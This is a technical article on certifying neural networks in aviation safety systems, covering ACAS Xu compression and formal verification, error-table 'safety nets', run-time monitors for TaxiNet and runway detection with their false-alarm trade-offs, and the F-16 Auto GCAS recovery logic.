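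Small design choices can also destroy the independence between the network and its monitor. Ordinary software usually crops and rescales images before the network receives them. If the monitor uses the same prepared images, a fault in that software gives both of them bad data. The software then has to meet level A too, which removes some of the saving. A monitor with its own sensor avoids this, but it helps only if engineers know which conditions make the network unreliable.

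Fenn and colleagues also found limits in newer designs from self-driving cars. One replaces a network's estimate with a safe worst-case value when the network outputs a high uncertainty, which fails if the estimate is wrong but the uncertainty is low. Another enlarges the box that a network draws around each object to ensure it contains the whole object, but this doesn't help when the network fails to detect an aircraft.

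Fenn and colleagues conclude that the established patterns remain valid in principle, but that engineers will have to adapt them to the ways learned components fail, and that complicated monitors may cancel much of the saving from a lower assurance level. Whether a second channel justifies a lower level also depends on what that channel does. In some designs, a network handles one part of the input range and a conventional channel handles the rest. This can save memory and power, but if either channel fails, the function is lost for that channel's share of the inputs, so they would require both to meet the full assurance level.

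## Collision avoidance: a neural network backed by a table of its errors

Researchers have developed a detailed design for ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In this design, a neural network and a conventional channel receive the same inputs. The conventional channel is a table of the network's known mistakes, with the correct answer for each.

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which all large airliners must carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives pilots vertical advice such as "do not climb". ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA has accepted ACAS Xa and that European airspace has been open to it since March 2025. Both versions take their advice from tables that engineers compute in advance. Researchers have proposed using neural networks to make those tables smaller.

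### How the table chooses an advisory

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. According to *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), the main aim is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A lesser aim is to avoid disturbing the pilot needlessly. A computer on the ground scores every action in every situation against these aims, and the equipment in the aircraft looks up the scores.

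Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table for horizontal advice in ACAS Xu. Seven values define a situation s: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. If Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in situation s, the system chooses

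a* = arg max Q(s, a),

which is the advisory with the highest score.

Sensors are imperfect, so the system scores each advisory in several plausible situations and weights each score by how likely the situation is. Suppose two situations have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A weak left turn scores 10 in the first and −50 in the second, for a weighted total of −14. A strong left turn scores 5 and 0, for a total of 3. The system chooses the strong turn, although the weak one is better in the likelier situation. It can also combine scores when there are several intruders. Both calculations need the scores themselves, so they would be impossible with a compressed table that kept only the best advisory for each situation.

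The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Designers thinned it by a factor of 180, which left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted to shrink it to less than 120 MB so that the system could run on older certified equipment. Modern hardware can hold 2 GB, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive. Simpler compression, which had been enough for the airliner version's vertical tables, could not shrink this table enough.

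Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. With an ordinary measure of error, the network's scores were close to the table's, but it often ranked the advisories wrongly because the best and second-best scores can differ by very little. It matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, which raised the figure to 90–94%. The network needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. In simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures, because it smoothed out the jumps between grid points. Disagreement with the table is therefore not always dangerous, although it needs an explanation.

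### What Reluplex proved about the early networks

The developers sped up the calculation by replacing the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test a new method of proof.

Each network has 300 units that replace a negative total with zero, so each unit is either active or inactive for a given input. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can check it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex initially allows units to violate the zero rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when a unit needs repeated repairs.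 Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Researchers wrote down ten properties and searched for inputs that violated them. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another property concerned the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. They proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and planned to retrain that network. The proofs cover every input in a region, including those between grid points, which no number of simulated encounters can do.

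But in the worst case, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) traces this to the either-or choice at each unit. Katz and colleagues could prove only for smaller networks that small changes in input never cause large changes in output anywhere in the input space. The ten properties also cover only what somebody thought to specify. Proving them does not prove that the networks agree with the table, or that an aircraft following them will avoid a collision.

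In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. They started from collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft safely out of range. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the system's own aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, they found encounters in which the early networks led to a collision.

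The networks also seem to be least accurate when a turn is needed, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched at least 92% of the entries for "clear of conflict" but only 57–70% of those that called for a turn. Some of this gap may come from changes to the tables, because the networks had probably learned from an earlier version. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million situations each, whereas the one Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in total. The comparison still shows how an average can mislead, since most situations in the tables require no turn and are easy to get right.

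### Building a safety net

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed to keep the compressed networks and store the parts of the table that they get wrong. They called the stored part a safety net. (Later authors use the term for the whole system.) In its simplest form, the method has five steps:

1. Train the network on every entry in the table, with none held back for testing. There are no new cases to prepare for, and memorising the data is the point.
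2. Run the trained network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, store the input together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, look for the current input in the store first. If it is there, use the stored advisory.
5. If it is not, use the network.

If a table has 1,000 entries and the network gets 990 right, the store holds the other ten and the combined system gets all 1,000 right. A worse network requires a larger store but does not make the combined system less accurate. Unlike most protective layers, the store does not have to determine during flight whether the network has gone wrong. It only has to match the input to one that engineers have already marked. Fenn and colleagues doubted that a monitor could detect every failure of a network, but the store does so for inputs on the grid.

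Damour and colleagues compared the network with the table over regions instead of at single points. They divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners, and accepted a box only if every advisory the network could give inside it was one the table could also give there. They first checked the boxes with a tool called DeepPoly. It overestimates the range of a network's outputs, so any box it accepts does meet the condition, but it leaves some boxes undecided. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and Reluplex and a similar solver then took two to three days on the remaining boxes.

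Fixing both aircraft's speeds and assuming no vertical separation limited the work to about 304,000 boxes, whereas covering every combination of speeds would have taken about 37 million. The two best networks matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, with fewer matches as the intruder got closer. The networks took up 122 MB or more, and the stores of their errors took up less than 0.2 MB.

### The German Aerospace Center's version

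In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advice, respectively. The systems come from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). After trying many network shapes, Christensen and colleagues found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units generally worked best.

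| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.) Both systems produce an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and ACAS X has to produce one every second.

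Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4 GiB for the ACAS X table. That comparison overstates the space saved by the safety nets, because the ACAS X table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and the new networks learned only the best-scoring advisory for each situation. A list of those advisories for the same grids, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety net for each system.

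The storage format explains much of this, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better one would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for certified equipment. The full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for a single HCAS network. So the study shows that the method can reproduce a table exactly, but not yet that it saves much memory.

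A network may also be unnecessary here. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and store identical branches only once. This shrank five tables from 944 MB each to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, without changing any advisory. The diagrams do not keep the scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time, a limitation they share with networks trained only on the winning advisory. If a system needs only the advisory, an exact conventional method is easier to assure than a network with a list of corrections.

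### The case for approval

Christensen and colleagues match the safety net to eleven of the learning assurance objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, some of which it meets only in part. The most important is the bound on generalisation. Statistical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful, but here engineers have checked every input on the grid and corrected every error, so the remaining error on the grid is exactly zero. The same check also tests the network against its requirements, since the table is the requirement. Christensen and colleagues also use it as evidence of stability, robustness and completeness.

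Christensen and colleagues' reading of the objectives is sensible, but it is their own, not EASA's. Their robustness evidence covers only the declared range of inputs, and they rely on range checks and the rest of the aircraft to handle anything outside it. An applicant would also have to repeat the comparison on the flight computer, where a small difference in rounding could reverse a close decision. Issue 02 still excludes networks at levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so this limit might rule out their system however well it met the objectives.

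Damour and colleagues had already put the argument into an assurance case with about 120 elements, based on ARP4754A. It starts from the claim that the table's decisions define correct behaviour. The networks, the store and the logic that switches between them must each meet requirements drawn from that claim. For robustness, the developers argue that they have identified every situation in which the network's decision differs from the table's, and that switching to stored entries handles each one.

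The case also includes a defeater, a reason its argument might fail. Nobody can trace the inside of a network, so Damour and colleagues accept that matching the tables may not be enough, even though authorities have recognised the tables as part of a standard. They respond by comparing the hybrid system with the real table in simulated encounters. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned the reasoning into reusable patterns tied to the draft international standard. They warn that the patterns are their own interpretation and may have to change with the final text.

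As with the fuel gauge, the easiest part of the case to challenge is the reference, which here is the table.

### Correct on the grid, and only as good as the table

Christensen and colleagues describe their system as 100% correct across the discretised input space. Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) uses the same method because rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to check. However, HCAS has grid points only every 9 degrees of bearing, so the true bearing may be up to 4.5 degrees from the nearest one. At a distance of 5,000 feet, an error of 4.5 degrees puts the intruder almost 400 feet to one side of the position the system uses.

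Julian and colleagues' horizontal table also uses the nearest grid point, so in that case rounding adds little new error. The airliner version instead blends the scores of surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues point out that blending can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it isn't the best at any corner. A system that rounds to a corner cannot reproduce that advice. The boxes that Damour and colleagues checked avoid this weakness but require much more computing.

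The table itself can also contain bad advisories. Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers to check a 2015 version of the airliner table. For each advisory, they derived the positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows it cannot have a near mid-air collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then checked the table's advisory at each of its 648.6 billion grid points against these safe regions. At about 15 billion points (2.3%), the advisory was potentially unsafe although a better one was available.

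In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, about ten seconds before they meet horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the aircraft levels off, and the intruder descends to within 70 feet of its altitude just as they meet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

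The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly straight except for the advised climb or descent, and that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely. ACAS X updates its advice every second and would often have corrected it. They also left out adjustments that the system makes in flight, and their figures do not describe the tables now in service. A longer paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal, Kouskoulas and colleagues extended the proof to later advisories and again discussed cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the proof.

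A safety net built from that 2015 table would have reproduced all 15 billion questionable entries and still counted as 100% correct. The network learns from the table and the store copies it, so a mistake in the table is a common-cause failure of both. Boniol and colleagues found a related problem in the newer tables, which violate four of the ten properties from the Reluplex study. One of the four is the property that Katz and colleagues had proved for 41 networks. The diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues presumably tested a version that refers only to advisories. Either the tables or the properties are wrong in those places, and they leave open which.

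Evidence that does not depend on the table would help more than a closer copy of it. Jeannin and colleagues talked with the developers about a final check that would compare each advisory with the safe regions and replace any that failed. This check could catch mistakes in the table or a network, as long as the aircraft behaved as the proof assumes. Julian and Kochenderfer instead calculated every way an encounter could unfold under a network's advice. They proved that networks for HCAS and VCAS were safe within stated limits on how the aircraft could move, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

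### Why the method needs a complete answer key

To build a safety net, engineers need a finite list of inputs and the right answer to each. Collision avoidance has both because designers computed the table before anyone trained a network. Recommended Cruise Level might also qualify, since Collins already had a conventional algorithm that could supply the answers.

The fuel gauge is harder to check exhaustively. Its geometric model can supply an answer for any set of readings, but six sensors with 100 steps each have 10¹² combinations. At 20 microseconds per combination, one processor would need about 230 days to check them all. That is feasible, but the table of errors could become very large if the network made many mistakes. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a network that finds a runway in a camera image. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and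 no table gives the runway's position in each one.

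## Camera guidance on the runway: monitors that judge when to distrust a network

Engineers cannot list a camera network's mistakes in advance, but they can check it while it is running and stop relying on it when a check fails. Research teams have tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway centreline, and on networks that find the runway during landing.

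### TaxiNet and the conditions it could not handle

TaxiNet uses each picture from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance left or right of the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering. Boeing developed the system for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and several outside teams studied versions of it.

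Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested one version in a flight simulator. They varied the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position in more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each. To pass, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It passed 55.2% of the runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1%. (Some of the starts were hard, up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off its direction.)

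Boeing had not told the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they looked for the causes of the network's failures in the results. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed and interrupted the markings. The network was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. That problem disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. When they repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true position, the aircraft always passed, so the network's estimates had caused the failures, not the steering.

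Retraining on a more varied set of images of the same size raised the best version's pass rate to 83% and cut its runway departures to 0.6%. That version still could not handle the intersection and failed about one run in six, so it needs a protective layer.

### Independent position estimates and a command to stop

Collins Aerospace built one. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration in which TaxiNet steers while other software watches the aircraft's position and can slow or stop it. Engineers call this kind of guarding run-time assurance. Collins used four monitors:

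- A GPS monitor tracks sideways movement by adding up satellite measurements of velocity. It is the preferred source.
- A computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It is the last resort and starts from the best estimate that either of the other two can supply.
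- A confidence monitor checks whether the camera images resemble TaxiNet's training data. The system uses it to decide when to recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also gives TaxiNet time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

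Collins tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These few chosen cases show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it would miss a failure or intervene unnecessarily.

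The GPS and inertial monitors are the strongest part of the design because they do not use images, so a shadow cannot directly cause errors in them. But they are not fully independent of the computer-vision monitor. If that monitor misidentified a seam in the concrete as the centreline, it could pass the error to the GPS monitor, and the inertial monitor could then start from the wrong position.

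A taxiing aircraft can also simply stop, but in later work on collision avoidance, Cofer's team needed a second, conventional planner for the system to switch to.

Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, with a crew in charge. According to Boeing (2025), the crew confirmed digital taxi instructions, then either steered by hand or switched on automatic taxiing. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the demonstrations were part of a project with EASA on regulatory requirements for safety-related AI.

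### Recalculating confidence while the aircraft moves

The Collins monitors estimate where the aircraft is. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated how confident anyone should be that it is within 2 metres of the centreline. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that updates itself at every time step. It divides the width of the runway into nine strips and gives each one a probability of containing the aircraft. Each update has four parts:

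1. The model predicts the new position from the previous one and from TaxiNet's last estimates, since those estimates determine the steering.
2. A set of 280 decision trees, trained separately from TaxiNet, gives its own probabilities for the position based on the current image.
3. A detector checks whether the image is an outlier. If it is, the model treats it as a poor guide to the position.
4. The model adds up the probabilities of the seven strips that lie within 2 metres of the centreline. It also projects the result two seconds ahead.

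If the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose the 30% threshold with the help of their industrial partners' engineering judgement. An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline is still on the runway, and a lower threshold would cause more stops.

In the simulator, the probability model was much better than TaxiNet's own estimates at detecting when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the centreline. One version of TaxiNet had been trained only on clear-weather images, and under an overcast sky its estimates revealed only 1% of these violations. The probability model detected 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the situations in which the aircraft was within the limit. At 11:45 on a clear morning, it detected 80% of the violations,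 compared with 20% for the network, and raised false alarms 2% of the time. It made no mistakes in three tests with another version of TaxiNet. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic", which seems right for five test conditions in one simulator.

A simpler response to a doubtful image is to read the camera again, and to abort after a set number of failures in a row. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, using rules extracted from a version of TaxiNet to indicate when the network's answer is more likely to be accurate. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed this check.

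If each picture were independent of the others, three failures in a row would happen about once in 170 attempts (0.179³). But successive pictures from a moving aircraft look much alike, and a shadow that spoils one will probably spoil the next, so the real number of aborts could be much higher. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images in use matches the test data, and they call relaxing that assumption an important task for future research.

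### Updating the assurance case between missions

The 2-metre claim is also part of TaxiNet's assurance case. Engineers normally write such a case before a system enters service and hope not to change it. A dynamic assurance case instead connects its claims to measurements taken during operation, so that confidence in the claims can rise or fall.

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) divide the updating into two loops. During a mission, software recolours the claims green, orange or red as data arrive, and under the strictest rule one red subclaim turns the claim above it red. Between missions, people can revise the argument, the risk estimates or the system itself. Asaadi and colleagues had given a sensible reason for this division: written arguments are meant to convince people, who need a settled version to review.

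The rule for revising a risk estimate is simple. Suppose engineers saw a dangerous error in 10 of 10,000 simulated taxi runs, so they assume a probability of 0.001. In the next 2,000 runs they should see about two. If they see two or fewer, the estimate stands. If they see eight, they combine the figures:

(10 + 8) / (10,000 + 2,000) = 0.0015.

They then recalculate the overall risk. If it exceeds the safety target, they stop operating. Otherwise, they can improve a safeguard or accept the increase.

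This rule can react too slowly. Eight errors in 2,000 runs is a rate of 0.004. If the true rate were still 0.001, eight or more errors would occur in only about one in 900 batches of that size. The most likely explanation is that the simulator produced too low an error rate, but the old simulated runs still pull the combined estimate down to 0.0015. Combining the two sets of runs makes sense only if they describe the same conditions, and the new data cast doubt on that.

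### Three places to check during a landing

A network that guides a landing must work from much farther away, and the aircraft cannot stop in the air while the system processes another image. EASA began studying such networks with the Swiss company Daedalean in July 2019. Their first joint report, published in March 2020, used visual landing guidance as its example and introduced the W-shaped process that EASA later adopted. A second project, on detecting other aircraft, ended in May 2021.

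According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a later edition of the second report, any guarantee of performance on new data requires checking that the inputs in flight come from the distribution that developers identified beforehand.

A landing system can check its inputs in two ways. The first is to confirm that the aircraft is within the operational design domain, for example less than 3 nautical miles from the runway and descending at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. Navigation equipment can supply these numbers, and engineers can verify the rules that compare them with the limits. The second is to check whether the camera image resembles the training images. If it doesn't, it is called out-of-distribution. A blurred image can be out-of-distribution even when the aircraft is within the operational design domain.

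The system can also check whether the output is plausible. If a network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, it produces eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra numbers let the system test whether the corners fit a runway of the known size. One badly placed corner will usually spoil the fit, but if the network marks all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they will fit perfectly and the test will miss the error. Other checks compare the outputs of several networks or look for sudden jumps in the output between images.

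The third place to check is inside the network. Engineers record the intermediate values the network produces when its answers are correct, and a monitor flags values that look different. This is meant to catch failures where the image seems ordinary and the output is plausible.

### How much risk three monitors removed

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) evaluated monitors of this kind in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They used one task, which was to draw a box around the runway in an image. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An output counted as correct only if its box closely matched the true one. The network failed on 20.2% of the test images.

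They then added three monitors. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the declared limits. The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how much detail the image contains) and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with those of the training images. The internal monitor compares values near the end of the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training. None of these monitors directly checks whether the network's output is plausible.

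The figures below are scaled to 1,000 images, and the last column follows from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

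Three numbers determine how much a monitor helps. The base failure rate b is how often the network is wrong, the detection rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of sound outputs that it rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

With all three monitors, b is 20.2%, d is 48% (97 of 202), and f is 39% (311 of 798). The system accepts 592 of the 1,000 outputs, and 105 of those (17.7%) are wrong. The monitors reject almost half of the wrong outputs, but they also reject so many sound ones that an accepted output is only slightly more reliable than an unmonitored one. Rejecting 408 outputs at random would remove about 82 wrong ones, only about 15 fewer than the monitors do.

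Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. That is true, but unrelated monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to keep the network within the conditions its evidence covers, even if that means rejecting images the network gets right. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors for illustration and conclude that the current false-alarm rate rules out safety-critical use.

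A much better system would still have trouble with false alarms. Suppose the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and a monitor rejects 99% of wrong outputs and 1% of sound ones. In a million images, the network makes 1,000 errors, and the monitor catches 990 and misses 10. About one accepted output in 100,000 is then wrong, a hundredfold improvement. But the monitor also rejects 9,990 sound outputs, about ten for every real error it catches.

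A camera taking ten images a second produces 1,200 during a two-minute approach, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs would reject about 12 on each landing. The system could ignore single missing outputs, but false alarms will tend to come in runs because consecutive images are similar. A long enough run might force the crew to abandon a good approach.

### Looking for runway features inside the network

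The internal monitor that Dario and colleagues used detects unusual values but doesn't show what they mean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a network has recognised enough of the runway to support its answer. They present this as a way to meet EASA's guidance on monitoring, which they read as covering a network's inputs, outputs and internal "situation representation". Treating the values inside a network as that representation is their own proposal.

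Valentin and colleagues trained a network to mark the four corners of a runway, using LARDv2, a collection of images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-map services. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers broke these descriptions down into combinations of 512 recurring features, with no more than eight active in any patch.

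They then sorted the features by how evenly each occurred across the four image sources. A feature that occurs at about the same rate in all four, such as a runway edge, probably relates to the task, so they called it content. They called a feature style if it occurs mainly in one or two sources, as a particular colour palette might. They split the features at the median, so half counted as content by definition. The part of the network that places the corners gave 82% of its weight to content features.

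That is reassuring, but it may not indicate much about accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch, gave 80% of its weight to content, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot explain this difference, which matters because errors of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

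The run-time monitor checks which features are active in an image. It rejects the image by default, and each active feature can only make acceptance more likely. In one setting it needed only 34 of the 512 features, 78% of which were content features. Valentin and colleagues tested it on images that contained the whole runway and on others cropped so that all four corners were out of view. Given one random image of each kind, the monitor gives the whole-runway image the better score about 96% of the time.

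This score is not a detection rate, which depends on the acceptance threshold engineers choose. A stricter threshold catches more bad images but also rejects more good ones. The test was also fairly easy, because the bad images contained none of the corners. It does not show how well the monitor would handle a runway partly hidden by fog, or an image in which the network recognised the runway but placed a corner ten pixels off.

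### When the monitor learns from the same data

A monitor trained on the same data as the network has the same gaps. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every image has a clear sky. A feature that responds to clear skies would occur evenly in all four sources, so their method would count it as content. The network could then rely on good weather, and the monitor would treat good weather as a sign that the runway is there.

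Consistent labelling errors can mislead both a network and its monitor, just as they can mislead two networks. Dario and colleagues trained their internal monitor on detections that the training labels marked as correct, so it would treat such errors as normal.

A monitor that reads the network's internal values can also fail along with the network, even when the data are good. Dario and colleagues ran a second experiment with artificially damaged images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, but the internal monitor caught only about 6% of those failures, probably because the noise had distorted the values it was checking. The image monitor caught every failure, but only because it rejected every image.

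With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of the images. The image monitor caught only about 16% of these failures, presumably because the blur left brightness and the other measurements within their normal ranges. Even with the internal monitor added, about 71% of the failures went undetected.

One remedy is to give the monitor different information. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a monitor for TaxiNet could use the weather and the time of day, and might do better to ignore both the camera images and the network's output. Such a monitor could be trained on simulated runs to flag clear afternoons as risky, without having to recognise shadows. But if the simulator did not show glare from a wet runway, the monitor could not be trained to treat glare as dangerous.

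The information also has to be available in flight. Dario and colleagues defined a domain that requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but their image collection had no weather records. Their domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, so it would have accepted an approach in thick fog if both were within limits.

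## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a simple system that overrides a complex one

A monitor needs much less information if its only job is to keep an aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has had such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and overrides the pilot, the complex component in this case. Engineers now use the same arrangement to guard against errors by learned controllers.

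Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot over Arizona passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

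### Finding the last safe moment

Accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA flight-test presentation from 2009, explains how the system steps in:

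1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion from equipment already on board.
2. It scans a stored map of terrain heights around the flight path. It sorts the points into distance bands and keeps only the highest in each, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. This consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5g pull and a climb.
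4. It compares that path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both. As long as the recovery would clear the ground, it does nothing.
5. When the recovery is about to become impossible, it takes control and flies it. It hands control back once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

The system checks the recovery path, not the path the pilot is flying, so a pilot can dive straight at a hillside without interference as long as a pull-up would still work.

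A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed V and angle γ, the delay and roll take t seconds, and the 5g pull then bends its path upwards with a net 4g. If the speed stays constant, the height lost is about

Vt sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ) / 4g.

At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) in a 30-degree dive, with t = 1 second, the aircraft loses 100 metres before the pull and 137 metres during it, so the recovery has to start at least 237 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it has to start at least 683 metres up. A fixed trigger height of 400 metres would start the recovery earlier than necessary in the first dive and too late to avoid the ground in the second.

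Skoog's team therefore measured the margin as available reaction time, the number of seconds the aircraft could delay pulling up and still just miss the ground. In the 30-degree dive, each second corresponds to 100 metres of height.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues admit this order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system but report that it was critical to pilots accepting the system.

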